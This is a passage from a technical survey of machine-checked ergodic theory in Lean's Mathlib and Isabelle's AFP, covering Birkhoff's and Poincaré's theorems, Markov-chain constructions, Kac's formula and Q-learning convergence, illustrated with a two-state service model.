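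Then the work stalled for most of a year, while Lean and Mathlib kept changing. When Oliver Butterley updated the code in May 2025, the repairs took hours and still left three uses of `sorry`. Reis filled those gaps within a day. In June, Butterley removed the extra hypothesis by replacing the function with a measurable version. The two functions differ only on a set of measure zero. The points whose orbits ever enter that set also have measure zero, because the map preserves the measure and there are only countably many steps, so the two functions have the same time averages at almost every point.

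On July 9, 2025, Butterley submitted the main theorem as pull request 26923, a proposed change that reviewers must approve, and opened several others for small lemmas that belonged elsewhere in Mathlib. More than a year had passed since Reis finished the proof, but little of that time went into the mathematics. Before a proof can enter Mathlib, someone must generalize its lemmas, remove duplicates and match the library's style, and volunteers do much of this in their spare time.

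Reis tried a second route in December 2025 and described it in the discussion Kudryashov had begun two years earlier. Reis had proved a maximal inequality, which bounds the measure of the set of points where a time average ever gets large. Reis planned to use it to extend convergence from functions for which it is easy to prove to all integrable functions. This would reuse part of the existing proof of von Neumann's theorem and work directly for vectors, as Kudryashov had wanted.

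### The present position

Morrison states in *Bourgain's polynomial ergodic theorem* that Mathlib has Birkhoff's pointwise theorem but not Bourgain's extension of it, which averages along times given by a polynomial, such as the squares. This note accompanies a problem in lean-eval, a benchmark for AI provers, and was online by July 2026. Morrison mentions Birkhoff's theorem only in passing, without a theorem name or date, but is a maintainer of Mathlib, and the word "pointwise" makes confusion with von Neumann's theorem unlikely. The discussions archived through February 2026 contain no mention of Mathlib accepting either of the two proofs. Reis was still planning a new proof on December 26, 2025, so Mathlib probably gained Birkhoff's theorem in the first half of 2026.

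Anyone who wants to rely on the theorem can check whether Mathlib has it in a few minutes by searching the current documentation for theorems about `birkhoffAverage`. They can also state the theorem in Lean and run `exact?`, a command that searches the library for a result that proves the goal. Gouezel used this command to find one of the lemmas that Reis had thought were missing. Reis had tried it too, but without success, because the lemma used a different notation for the maximum of two numbers. So if `exact?` finds nothing, it's a good idea to rephrase the statement and try again.

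Kac's formula and Kingman's theorem do not come up in any of these discussions. This is only weak evidence that Mathlib lacks them, but an author should plan to prove them, as well as Oseledets' theorem. Oseledets' theorem gives the growth rates of a random product of matrices in every direction, whereas Kingman's gives only the fastest. These rates are called Lyapunov exponents. Morrison's *Lai-Sang Young entropy–dimension–Lyapunov theorem* expresses them using helper definitions that come with the problem, which suggests that Mathlib had no definition to reuse. Gouezel's Isabelle entry does not include Oseledets' theorem.

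Some Lean results are outside Mathlib. Reis's original proof is in lua-vr's package *BirkhoffErgodicThm*, whose latest version is from June 2025 and builds with a release candidate of Lean 4.21. It will probably need further repairs to work with a current Mathlib. Atlas, a separate Lean library, also states Birkhoff's theorem for integrable real functions and probability measures, with the conditional expectation as the limit. Users should run `#print axioms` on a theorem from such a library before building on it.

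Two newer collections try to prevent this kind of decay. The maintainers of Lean Pool's *lean-pool* keep finished projects free of `sorry` and working with the latest Mathlib. They rely on automatic checks and language models' judgment instead of Mathlib's demanding human review. In Tau Ceti, AI systems write all the code, while people direct and review the plans. Results can enter both collections faster than they can enter Mathlib, so both are good places to look for Kac's formula or Kingman's theorem. However, they get less human review, so users have more reason to read the definitions closely.

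A list called 1000+ theorems shows which well-known theorems have been formalized in Isabelle, Lean and other proof assistants. Michael Rothgang, who took part in the discussion that Reis began, guessed in June 2025 that its Lean entries were fairly complete, but wanted the Isabelle, Rocq and Metamath communities to add more data. A theorem with a blank entry for one of those three systems may therefore still have been formalized there. Rocq and HOL4 have libraries of measure theory and integration that an author could build on.

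The table compares the two main libraries. "None known" means that an author should search before starting a proof.

| Result | Isabelle (AFP) | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fekete's lemma | Yes | Yes |
| Poincaré's recurrence theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Kac's formula | Yes, general and ergodic forms | None known |
| Von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem | Not in Gouezel's entry, which has convergence of integrals in Birkhoff's theorem | Yes, since 2023 |
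| Birkhoff's pointwise theorem | Yes, general and ergodic forms | Yes by July 2026, according to Morrison |
| Strong law of large numbers | Yes, in a separate entry by Eberl | Yes, also for vectors |
| Factors of a system | Yes | In progress in November 2025 |
| Kingman's theorem | Yes | None known |
| Oseledets' theorem | Not in Gouezel's entry | None known |

### Which to pick

Isabelle is the clear choice for proving a growth rate or a mean return time, because the AFP already contains the theorem needed for each and its maintainers keep them working. Both libraries contain what is needed to prove recurrence, so that proof can be done in whichever system the model is already written in.

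The choice is less clear for long-run averages, but Isabelle is safer for a new project because its library has had Birkhoff's theorem for about a decade. An author who prefers Lean would first need to find the theorem in the current Mathlib. If the steps are independent, the strong law of large numbers is enough, and both libraries have it.

With a little more work, the strong law also covers the example service. Each cycle is an OK period averaging 100 steps followed by a FAULTY period averaging 5, and the lengths of different periods are independent. Applying the strong law to each kind of period gives a long-run FAULTY fraction of 5/105, or 1/21, as before. The author has to prove the independence, but not that the shift preserves a measure. This works because the service starts afresh each time it recovers. A system whose behaviour depends on its whole past may never start afresh, and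 then the author needs Birkhoff's theorem.

When the rest of a project is already in Lean and the author needs Kingman's theorem, one option is to translate Gouezel's proof, with AI doing much of the writing. It takes less work to make Kingman's theorem an explicit hypothesis of the final result and prove everything else. Readers can then see the dependency in the statement, but `#print axioms` will not report it, because a hypothesis is not an axiom. The hypothesis must state the theorem's conditions exactly. If it omits the integrability condition, for example, the hypothesis is false and the final result is vacuous.

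## Turning a system into a measure-preserving map

The theorems of Poincaré, Birkhoff and Kingman apply to a map that preserves a measure, but an engineer usually starts with a rule that gives the probabilities of what the system does next. Getting from the rule to the map takes four steps: writing down the rule, building the probability measure on infinite runs, finding a stationary starting distribution, and proving that the shift is ergodic. For the example service, each step takes a few lines on paper. In a proof assistant, most of the effort goes into connecting libraries that different people wrote for different purposes.

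### Step 1: the transition rule

Mathematicians call such a rule a Markov kernel. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, defines it by two conditions. For each state x, κ(x, ·) is a probability distribution, here the distribution of the next state. For each measurable set B of states, κ(x, B) is a measurable function of x. With finitely many states the second condition holds automatically, and the kernel is a table in which each row adds up to 1. The service has this one:

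| Now | Next OK | Next FAULTY |
|---|---|---|
| OK | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| FAULTY | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The state must contain everything that the next step depends on. The two-state table cannot describe a service with the earlier watchdog, which forces a recovery after three FAULTY steps, because the chance of recovery then depends on how long the service has been down. Splitting FAULTY into a first, second and third step of downtime fixes this and gives a four-state table. No proof assistant can detect the mistake of using the two-state table here, because that table is a valid kernel for a different system.

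Mathlib's name `IsMarkovKernel` may also confuse Lean users. It means only that each κ(x, ·) has total probability 1. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* that it is unrelated to the Markov property, under which the future depends on the past only through the current state.

### Step 2: the measure on infinite runs

The kernel and an initial distribution determine the probability of any finite beginning of a run. If the service starts from its stationary distribution, it begins OK, FAULTY, FAULTY with probability 20/21 × 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.0076. But a long-run claim is about infinite runs, and each infinite run of the service has probability zero, so we can't find the claim's probability by adding up the probabilities of individual runs.

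The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees exactly one probability measure on infinite runs that agrees with these products on every finite beginning. The proof that Marion formalized starts with the sets of runs determined by finitely many steps, such as "FAULTY at step 3", whose probabilities are already known. Extending these probabilities to all measurable sets requires showing that they tend to zero along any shrinking sequence of such sets with no run in common. Suppose they stay above some ε > 0. Then there is a first state from which the chance of landing in each of the sets is still at least ε, then a second state with the same property, and so on. These states form a run that belongs to every set in the sequence, which is a contradiction.

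Mathlib contains this theorem in a very general form. The distribution of the next state can depend on the entire history, and the type of state can change from one step to the next. So step 2 works for practically any system, including one that learns. Isabelle has had the theorem since 2017, thanks to Hölzl. According to Marion, the Isabelle version requires the same state space at every step, because Isabelle has no dependent types, but an ordinary system meets this requirement anyway.

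For Markov chains, Hölzl's *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL* characterizes the measure by an "iteration rule". The average of a quantity over all runs from state s is obtained by averaging over the runs from each next state t, then averaging the results over t according to the kernel. A run from s begins with the state after s, so s must be prepended if it is to count. The AFP entry *Markov Models* contains the construction, and Hölzl's *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* carries it out for arbitrary state spaces, including real-valued states such as temperatures.

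### Step 3: a stationary start

One step of the kernel leaves a stationary distribution π unchanged. For the service, π gives OK and FAULTY the probabilities 20/21 and 1/21 found earlier. Stationarity concerns only single steps, but the theorems need the shift to preserve the measure on whole runs.

To prove this, take any measurable set A of runs, and let a(OK) and a(FAULTY) be the probabilities that a run belongs to A if it starts in OK or in FAULTY. Dropping the first step of a run that starts in OK leaves a run that starts in OK with probability 0.99 and in FAULTY with probability 0.01. With the stationary start, the probability that the shifted run belongs to A is therefore

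(20/21)(0.99 a(OK) + 0.01 a(FAULTY)) + (1/21)(0.2 a(OK) + 0.8 a(FAULTY)) = (20/21) a(OK) + (1/21) a(FAULTY).

The right-hand side is the probability that the original run belongs to A, so the shift preserves the measure. The same calculation works for any kernel with a stationary distribution, with integrals in place of the sums. In Isabelle, it takes one use of the iteration rule. In Lean, an author can instead check that the shifted run has the right probabilities for finite beginnings, then use the uniqueness part of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. The converse also holds. The lecture notes *Invariant Measures* state that a distribution m is invariant if and only if the time-shifted process is a Markov chain that again starts from m.

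For two states, the easiest approach is to write down the stationary distribution, 20/21 and 1/21, and have the proof assistant check the arithmetic. A larger model may need a theorem that a stationary distribution exists. In *Stochastic Matrices and the Perron-Frobenius Theorem*, Thiemann (2017) proved in Isabelle that every finite chain has one, and that it is unique if the chain is irreducible (every state can reach every other). Thiemann also linked these results to the Markov chains already in the AFP.

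Lean's results on stationary distributions are newer and mostly outside Mathlib. In April 2025, de Medeiros asked in *Stationary distribution of Markov chains* (2025) what Mathlib had proved about them, and Rémy Degenne replied that it had a definition "but nothing about it". That definition, in *Invariance of measures along a kernel*, is the one used here, and requires that pushing the measure through the kernel gives the same measure back. In December 2025, *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) gave the first Lean 4 proof of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which implies that an irreducible finite chain has a unique stationary distribution. In October 2026, the Lean files for *Occupation counts of rarely switching Markov chains* (2026) still assumed a positive eigenvector, because Mathlib had no Perron–Frobenius theorem for the continuous-time counterpart of the matrices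 covered by that proof.

A system with infinitely many states may have no stationary starting distribution. The lecture notes *Invariant Distributions* give the example of a random walk on the integers that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. A stationary distribution would have to give every integer the same probability, but infinitely many equal numbers cannot add up to 1. An unlimited queue that receives requests faster than it can serve them has no stationary distribution either.

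### Step 4: ergodicity

Now let A be an invariant set of runs, so that a run belongs to A exactly when the shifted run does. For a run that starts in OK this gives

a(OK) = 0.99 a(OK) + 0.01 a(FAULTY),

and therefore a(OK) = a(FAULTY). Call the common value c. Whether a run belongs to A doesn't depend on its first n steps, and after those steps the service carries on like a fresh run from its current state. So the probability of A is still c once the first n steps are known, whatever they were. In other words, A is independent of every event that finitely many steps decide, and by a standard extension argument it is independent of every measurable event. That includes A itself, which gives c = c × c. Hence c is 0 or 1, and the shift is ergodic.

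For a larger irreducible chain, only the first part of the argument changes. Each a(s) is now the average of a over the possible next states. If a is largest at some state, then a must take that same value at all of its possible next states, since otherwise their average would be smaller. The same applies to their successors, and because the chain can reach every state, a is constant.

This proof does not require the chain to be aperiodic. A chain is aperiodic if, for each state, the possible return times have no common divisor greater than 1. A system that strictly alternates between two states is periodic, but its shift is still ergodic, with every run spending half its time in each state. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, like many other works on Markov chains, uses "ergodic" for chains that are both irreducible and aperiodic. Aperiodicity matters for proving that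 the distribution at step n converges. Anyone who finds a Lean theorem about "ergodic" chains should check which meaning applies.

If the steps are independent, the required results are already in Isabelle. Eberl's *The shift operator on an infinite product measure* proves that the shift preserves the measure and is ergodic. The shift is ergodic because an invariant event does not depend on the first n steps for any n, so it has probability 0 or 1 by Kolmogorov's zero–one law.

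The service's steps are not independent, but we can still use the same product measure by treating the service as a deterministic program that reads one fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step. An OK service breaks if the number is below 0.01, and a FAULTY one recovers if it is below 0.2. A point is now the current state together with an infinite sequence of random numbers, and the map updates the state and discards the number it used. The unused numbers are independent of the new state, so the map preserves the product of π with the measure on the random numbers. The ergodicity proof above carries over almost word for word. This approach does not require the Markov chain libraries.

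### The missing links

Gouezel's entry has no section on Markov chains. *Markov Models* formalizes them, and its theory *Classifying Markov Chain States* covers recurrence and stationary distributions. An Isabelle author will probably have to write the connection between the two entries.

| To be supplied | Isabelle | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Transition rule | Yes | Yes, in Mathlib |
| Measure on infinite runs | Yes, in *Markov Models* | Yes, in Mathlib (Marion) |
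| Stationary distribution of a finite irreducible chain | Yes (Thiemann) | Outside Mathlib |
| The shift preserves the measure | For independent steps (Eberl) | None known for Markov chains |
| The shift is ergodic | For independent steps (Eberl) | None known for Markov chains |

Several Lean projects have reusable pieces. Atlas' *MarkovChainConstruction* builds the measure on runs from a kernel and an initial distribution and proves the Markov property for the next step. The project behind *Shift-invariant σ-algebra and conditional expectation* has the invariant sigma-algebra of the shift. Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* lists a measure on runs and a unique stationary distribution for irreducible, aperiodic finite chains. Lean Pool includes Zhang's library and a pointwise Birkhoff theorem.

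The remaining work can be larger than it looks on paper. Zhang needed the fact that, given the history up to some step, one can compute the expected value of a quantity k steps later from the current state and the kth power of the transition table. Most textbooks would omit the proof. In Lean it took about 1,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the project, because Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly and builds the measure on runs for kernels that can depend on the whole history. The ergodicity proof in step 4 needs a similar fact where it restarts the service after n steps. I expect formalizing that restart, rather than the algebra, to take most of the time.

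### Proving a concrete map ergodic in Lean

Irreducibility helps only with Markov chains. A deterministic map needs an argument suited to it, and the best worked example in Lean comes from number theory. In *A formalisation of Gallagher's ergodic theorem*, Nash (2023) proved that, given error bounds that depend only on the denominator, either almost every real number or almost none has infinitely many rational approximations within those bounds. The Lean version assumes that the bounds tend to zero. The proof relies on certain maps of the circle being ergodic.

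The simplest of these maps multiplies a point y of a circle of circumference 1 by a whole number n ≥ 2 and discards the integer part. For n = 2 it is the coin-toss shift in another form, because doubling y drops the first digit of its binary expansion. Mathlib's general theory of measures on groups made it easy to prove that the map preserves the length measure, but proving ergodicity took more work.

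Let s be an invariant set of positive measure. Rotating the circle by 1/n^i leaves s unchanged, because after i applications of the map the rotation has become a whole number of turns. So s consists of n^i identical pieces, evenly spaced around the circle, and it fills the same proportion, μ(s), of every arc of length 1/n^i. By Lebesgue's density theorem, s has a point around which the proportion of these arcs that s fills tends to 1 as i grows. But this proportion is μ(s) for every i, so μ(s) = 1.

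Nash first had to add the density theorem to Mathlib, and did so for a much wider class of spaces than the circle. The whole project took 27 pull requests and just over 3,500 lines. The final proof of Gallagher's theorem was about 30 lines on paper and 101 in Lean, so most of the code was preparation that others can now reuse.

One reusable result is a lemma for transferring ergodicity between two descriptions of the same system. Nash also needed the map that sends y to ny + x. Shifting the origin by x/(n − 1) turns this map into multiplication by n, so it is ergodic too. An engineer can likewise use the lemma to prove ergodicity in convenient coordinates and transfer it back to the original ones, provided the change of coordinates is reversible and preserves the measure.

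### When the system settles into one of several regimes

Step 4 fails if there is more than one regime that a system can enter and never leave, as with the two kinds of installation described earlier. Suppose a system goes after start-up into a regime where it is faulty 1% of the time with probability 0.9, and into one where it is faulty 20% of the time with probability 0.1. The mean fault fraction is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, but almost every run has a long-run average of 0.01 or 0.2.

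Gouezel remarks in the Isabelle theory *Ergodicity* that one can regard any measure-preserving map as an average of ergodic ones, at least on the standard kinds of measure space. For a finite chain, the ergodic parts are the regimes.

A reader of such a proof should check the choice of stationary starting distribution most carefully. A chain with two closed regimes has infinitely many stationary distributions, one for every way of dividing the probability between them. If the chosen one puts all the probability on the good regime, the shift is ergodic, and the kernel will accept a proof that almost every run is faulty 1% of the time. The proof is correct, but its measure gives probability zero to the other regime, where a tenth of real systems end up.

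To avoid this, the author can prove the long-run average separately for each regime and calculate the probability of entering each one from the system's actual starting state. The result is a statement such as "with probability 0.9, the long-run fault fraction is at most 0.05", and if that probability is too low, the design has to change.

### When the system starts somewhere else

Few systems start in their stationary distribution. A new service always starts in the state OK, so the shift does not preserve the measure on its runs. The probability of FAULTY after n steps is (1 − 0.79^n)/21, which rises from 0 towards 1/21 without reaching it.

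A theorem about almost every run with a stationary start also holds for almost every run that starts OK. This is because the stationary measure on runs is a mixture of the measure for runs that start OK, with weight 20/21, and the measure for runs that start FAULTY, with weight 1/21. If a set of exceptional runs has measure zero in the mixture, it has measure zero in both parts. The same argument works for any starting state with positive stationary probability, which includes every state in a finite irreducible chain.

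A more general concept covers cases where the distribution never settles. According to the lecture notes *Ergodicity*, a measure μ is asymptotically mean stationary if the averages

(1/t)(μ(C) + μ(T⁻¹C) + … + μ(T^−(t−1)C))

converge for every measurable set C. The limit m(C) defines a probability measure, the stationary mean, and the map preserves it. Take the system that strictly alternates between two states and always starts in the first. Its probability of being in the first state goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which does not converge, but the averages converge to 1/2.

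This helps because μ and m give the same probability to every invariant set. The set of runs whose FAULTY fraction tends to 1/21 is invariant, since dropping the first step doesn't change a long-run fraction. If an author proves that this set has probability 1 under m, it also has probability 1 under μ. The same is true of any other claim that is unaffected by dropping the first steps of a run. But the claim that the service is FAULTY at step 5 with probability 1/21 does not carry over to μ, since a service that starts OK has a probability of about 0.033 of being FAULTY at that step.

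When the state is continuous, a single starting point usually has stationary probability zero, so a result for "almost every start" may not cover the one the system actually uses. Suppose a controller picks a fresh setting uniformly at random between 0 and 1 at each step, unless its current setting is exactly 0, which never changes. The uniform distribution is stationary, and the average setting tends to 1/2 from almost every start, but if the controller powers on at 0, the average stays at 0.

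*A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* gives two conditions that together exclude this. The first is that, from every starting point, the probability that the distribution after n steps puts on sets of stationary measure zero must tend to zero as n grows. The controller violates this condition when it starts at 0. The second is that, from almost every starting point, the part of the stationary distribution that the system cannot reach in n steps must also shrink to nothing. Under a mild measurability assumption, both conditions hold if and only if the distribution after n steps converges to the stationary one from every starting point. An invariant event then has the same probability from every starting point, so the long-run averages are the same too.

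Some claims don't need a stationary distribution. In *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models*, Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) built Leonides, a Lean tool for proving that a simulated system reaches a target with probability 1 from any configuration. The user supplies two functions of the state, called the drift and the variant. The drift must not increase on average at any step. The variant must have at least some fixed chance of decreasing at each step and must be bounded by a known function of the drift. For a server with an unlimited queue, the queue length serves as both functions if requests arrive more slowly than the server completes them. The queue then empties with probability 1, whatever its initial length. Labbadi and colleagues also handle queues with timeouts and retries, for which queueing theory may have no exact formula. Their rules give reachability and expected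 times, but not the fraction of time that the queue is empty.

### When the system learns or its environment changes

The most serious objection to using ergodic theory for AI systems is that these systems change. Developers update them, users change their behaviour, and some systems learn while they run. Step 2 still gives a measure on the infinite runs of such a system, but step 3 may be impossible.

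Suppose a vendor alternates between two releases, one FAULTY 1/21 of the time and the other 1/5, and keeps each release in service twice as long as the one before. The fraction of FAULTY steps never converges, as with the controller whose OK and FAULTY periods kept doubling, but swings between about 0.098 and 0.149. This system isn't asymptotically mean stationary either.

If the version number increases forever, making it part of the state to restore a fixed rule leaves the system with no stationary starting distribution. If there were one, some version would have positive probability, and by Poincaré's recurrence theorem almost every run starting with that version would return to it, which is impossible because the number only increases. The same argument applies to a learning algorithm whose step size depends on time, because its state must include a clock.

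The objection does not rule out every changing system. If the load on a service follows a daily cycle, the author can add the hour to the state. The resulting chain is periodic, which does not prevent it from being ergodic. A learner with a constant step size also follows a fixed rule once its parameters are part of the state, and it may have a stationary distribution, although this has to be proved. Software updates call for a separate claim about each release, describing how it would behave in the long run if it were never replaced.

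Some long-run theorems about learning do not need the learner to be stationary, and Zhang proved two of them in Lean. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. When the program takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves q(s, a) a small way towards r + γ max_b q(s′, b). Linear temporal difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a fixed way of acting as a weighted sum of features of the state.

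Zhang's theorem for Q-learning assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for choosing actions, and an irreducible and aperiodic chain of state–action pairs. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1. Under these assumptions, the estimates converge to the optimal values on almost every run. The theorem for linear TD has similar assumptions and also requires that no feature be redundant. Neither theorem requires the chain to start in its stationary distribution.

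The proofs replace Birkhoff's theorem with a special case of a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. Let z_n ≥ 0 measure the error after n updates, and suppose that, given everything so far, the expected value of z_{n+1} is at most

(1 − T_n) z_n + C T_n²,

where C is a constant and the positive numbers T_n have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Then z_n tends to zero on almost every run. The first term pulls the error down often enough to eliminate it, while the total amount of noise stays finite.

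Successive samples from a running system depend on each other, so a single update can be biased. Zhang deals with this by grouping the updates into blocks. The effect of the state at the start of a block decays geometrically, so the biases in the block add up to very little, and the block as a whole behaves almost as if its samples came from the stationary distribution. The environment's stationary distribution therefore still matters, although the learner has none. The limit of 2/3 on ν comes from this method, not from Q-learning itself.

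Machine checking is clearly useful here because published convergence proofs in this field have been unreliable. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper with a major result that is entirely wrong, judging by its authors' erratum, and a standard textbook whose second edition fixes a major gap in the first.

The theorems answer only part of the objection, though. Because the policy is fixed, the program's estimates never affect its actions or the experience it learns from, and the environment follows the same rule throughout. Most deployed learners act on what they have learned, so their transition rule changes with their estimates. Zhang expects such cases, including Q-learning with a changing policy and policy gradient methods, to need major changes to the framework. The optimal values also depend on the reward that the designers wrote down. If that reward ignores some kind of failure, the convergence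 theorem does not limit how often a program that follows the learned values will fail in that way.

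## Proving that a state recurs, and how often

In a finite Markov chain, the transition table shows which states the system can return to. Poincaré's theorem proves recurrence without using the details of the transition rule. It requires only a measure-preserving map and a finite total measure, so it also covers systems with continuous states or unlimited memory.

### Why almost every point returns

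Let T preserve a finite measure μ, let A be a measurable set, and let R be the set of points of A that never return to A. The theorem's first claim is that R has measure zero.

The set T⁻ⁿR contains the points that are in R after exactly n steps. No two of the sets R, T⁻¹R, T⁻²R, … overlap. If a point x were in both T⁻ᵐR and T⁻ⁿR, with m < n, then Tᵐx would be in R and would return to R n − m steps later. This is impossible because R is part of A, and points of R never return to A.

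Because T preserves the measure, all these sets have measure μ(R). The first N of them therefore have total measure N × μ(R), which cannot exceed the measure of the whole space. This holds for every N, so μ(R) = 0.

Gouezel's *Recurrence* uses nearly the same argument in Isabelle. It starts with a set that does not meet any of its preimages and shows that the set's measure is smaller than every positive number. Mathlib has a separate lemma for the step that compares sizes: if n × μ(s) is larger than the measure of the whole space, then some point of s returns to s in fewer than n steps. In the example service, the runs that begin in FAULTY have measure 1/21, so n = 22 works, and at least one of these runs is FAULTY again within 21 steps. The lemma uses only the measure 1/21, so it does not take into account that 80% of these runs are FAULTY again at the next step.

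### From one return to infinitely many

Both libraries prove the theorem in two stages. They first show that a map preserving a finite measure is conservative, meaning that every set of positive measure contains points that return to it. They then show that under any conservative map, almost every point of a set returns to it infinitely often. The second stage also works when the total measure is infinite, as long as the map is known to be conservative.

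For the second stage, Gouezel considers a point of A that visits A only finitely many times. At its last visit, its orbit is in R, the set of points of A that never return to A. The original point is therefore in T⁻ⁿR for some n ≥ 0. Each of these sets has measure zero, and there are countably many of them, so their union also has measure zero.

Mathlib's *Conservative systems* instead first shows that for every n there is some m > n such that the points of s that are back in s after m steps have positive measure. Let s_n be the set of points of s that are never in s at step n or later. If s_n had positive measure, then by the same result some of its points would be back in s_n, and therefore in s, after more than n steps. This contradicts the definition of s_n, so every s_n has measure zero.

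In Isabelle the conclusion reads

`AE x ∈ A in M. x ∈ recurrent_subset_infty A`

where `AE` means "for almost every" and `recurrent_subset_infty A` is the set of points of A that visit A infinitely often. The Lean version is

`∀ᵐ x ∂μ, x ∈ s → ∃ᶠ n in atTop, f^[n] x ∈ s`

Here `f^[n] x` is the point after n steps, `∀ᵐ` means "for almost every", and `∃ᶠ n in atTop` means "for arbitrarily large n". Replacing `∃ᶠ` with a plain `∃` would make the statement trivial, since n = 0 would satisfy it, while replacing it with `∀ᶠ` would mean that the point eventually stays in s, which is usually false.

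A state with real-valued coordinates may never recur exactly. Rotation of a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn never brings any point back to where it started. Mathlib therefore also has a topological version:

`∀ᵐ x ∂μ, ∀ s ∈ 𝓝 x, ∃ᶠ n in atTop, f^[n] x ∈ s`

Almost every point x returns infinitely often to every neighbourhood s of x. This doesn't follow immediately from the first version, because the set of exceptions there depends on s, and a space usually has uncountably many neighbourhoods. Mathlib assumes that open sets are measurable and that the topology is second countable, which means that every open set is a union of sets from one countable list. The first version then applies to each set on the list, and the exceptions together still have measure zero.

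According to UCLA's *MATH 275B notes* (2025), Paul Ehrenfest and Tatiana Afanassjewa thought that the trajectory of a mechanical system visits every point of its space. This turned out to be impossible, and the weaker proposal was that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point. The topological theorem shows only that it comes arbitrarily close to its starting point.

Both libraries also prove that if T is conservative, so is the map that takes N steps at once. Suppose an operator checks a stationary system only at midnight and finds it in a good state. Almost surely, the operator will find it in a good state at infinitely many later midnights. This result is immediate when the measure is finite, because taking N steps at once preserves the same measure. Gouezel calls it nontrivial for conservative maps in general. He finds a sequence of waiting times such that the sum of any consecutive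 block of them is a possible return time, and chooses a block whose sum is a multiple of N.

### Good states recur, and so do bad ones

Poincaré's theorem can guarantee liveness, meaning that something desirable keeps happening, but only for runs that begin in the good set A. Other runs may never reach A, for example because the system settled into a different regime at start-up.

If T is ergodic and A has positive measure, almost every run reaches A, even if it starts elsewhere. To prove this, let U be the set of runs that reach A at some step. Any run that is in U after one step was already in U, so T⁻¹U is part of U. The two sets have the same finite measure, so they differ only by a set of measure zero, and ergodicity then implies that U has measure zero or full measure. Since U contains A, which has positive measure, U has full measure. Gouezel proves this result for ergodic conservative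 maps under the name `preimages_conull`. For the service with a stationary start, it implies that almost every run is OK infinitely often.

The theorem applies equally to bad states. Let B be the set of runs that begin in a bad state, and suppose that the shift preserves the probability measure μ on runs. There are two possibilities:

- If μ(B) = 0, almost no run ever visits a bad state.
- If μ(B) > 0, bad states do occur with positive probability, and almost every run that visits one does so infinitely often.

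The first case is quick to prove. The runs that are in a bad state at step n form the set T⁻ⁿB, which has the same measure as B, namely zero. A countable union of such sets still has measure zero.

For the second case, let R now be the set of points of B that do not return to B infinitely often. R has measure zero by Poincaré's theorem. Take a run that visits B at least once but only finitely often, and let k be the step of its first visit. The run is in B at step k and does not return infinitely often, so its starting point is in T⁻ᵏR. Each T⁻ᵏR has measure zero, and so does their union. Mathlib has this result as `ae_forall_image_mem_imp_frequently_image_mem`, for any conservative map and any measurable set.

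So with a stationary start, almost every run that fails at least once fails infinitely often. To prove that a system fails only finitely often, one has to prove that almost every run has no failures. If the map is also ergodic and μ(B) > 0, almost every run fails infinitely often, however small μ(B) is. For example, at one step per second, a failure state with stationary probability 10⁻¹² recurs about once every 32,000 years on average.

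In the earlier example, where developers keep fixing bugs and the system fails at step k with probability 1/k², almost every run has finitely many failures. The theorem does not apply there, because the failure probability keeps falling and so the shift does not preserve the measure on runs. A system has finitely many failures in almost every run only if the bad state is impossible or the system keeps changing.

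The first case of the dichotomy is easy to misuse. Suppose that each FAULTY step of the service has a one-in-a-million chance of moving to a DESTROYED state, from which it never recovers. The only stationary distribution then gives DESTROYED probability 1, so FAULTY has measure zero and a proof assistant will accept a proof that almost no run is ever FAULTY. But a new service starts in the OK state and goes through a million FAULTY steps on average before it is destroyed. The theorem applies to runs whose starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, and those runs start in the DESTROYED state. A reader should therefore check that the real starting state has positive stationary probability before taking "measure zero" to mean "never".

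When states are continuous, the bad set in a safety claim should include everything within the tolerance that matters physically. If a temperature has a continuous distribution, the set of runs that start at exactly 100 degrees has measure zero, so almost no run ever reaches exactly 100 degrees. But the set of runs that start between 99.9 and 100.1 degrees may have positive measure, and if it does, almost every run of an ergodic system enters that range infinitely often.

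### Return times and the induced map

The first return time r(x) of a point x in A is the smallest n ≥ 1 for which T^n x is in A. For a run that begins FAULTY, OK, OK, FAULTY, the return time to FAULTY is 3.

The formal definition needs a value for points that never return. The UCLA notes use infinity, while Gouezel uses 0 for these points and for every point outside A. So in Isabelle, proving that the return time is at most 5 does not by itself show that any point returns. For example, under the map that adds 1 to every integer, no point ever returns, so every return time is 0 and the bound holds everywhere. Under a conservative map, almost every point of A returns, but the user still has to restrict the claim to points of A.

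The induced map T_A sends each point of A to its next position in A:

T_A(x) = T^(r(x)) x.

For the service, T_A drops everything before the next FAULTY step. If x is in A, the return times of x, T_A x, T_A² x and so on are the gaps between successive visits to A. Gouezel proves that if T is conservative and preserves the measure, then T_A preserves the measure on A. So for a run chosen at random among those that begin in A, every gap has the same distribution as the first. The thousandth gap between FAULTY steps is on average as long as the first, even in a system whose behaviour depends on its entire past. Under an invariant probability measure, recovery therefore cannot keep getting slower with age.

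Gouezel introduces the induced map mainly because it can replace a system of infinite measure with one of finite measure. If A has measure 1, then T_A preserves a probability measure even if the whole space has infinite measure. This requires the original map T to be conservative. The map that adds 1 to every integer, for example, is not conservative. On the non-negative integers, the same map does not preserve counting measure, because {0} has one element and its preimage is empty.

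### Kac's formula

To prove Kac's formula, that the mean return time over the points of A is 1/μ(A) for an ergodic map, let E_n be the set of points that first enter A at step n, counting step 0, so that E_0 is A itself. Let D_n be the set of points of A whose return time is n. Now take a point x for which Tx is in E_n. If x is outside A, it first enters A at step n + 1. If x is in A, it first returns at step n + 1. So T⁻¹E_n splits into E_{n+1} and D_{n+1}, and because T preserves the measure,

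μ(E_n) = μ(E_{n+1}) + μ(D_{n+1}).

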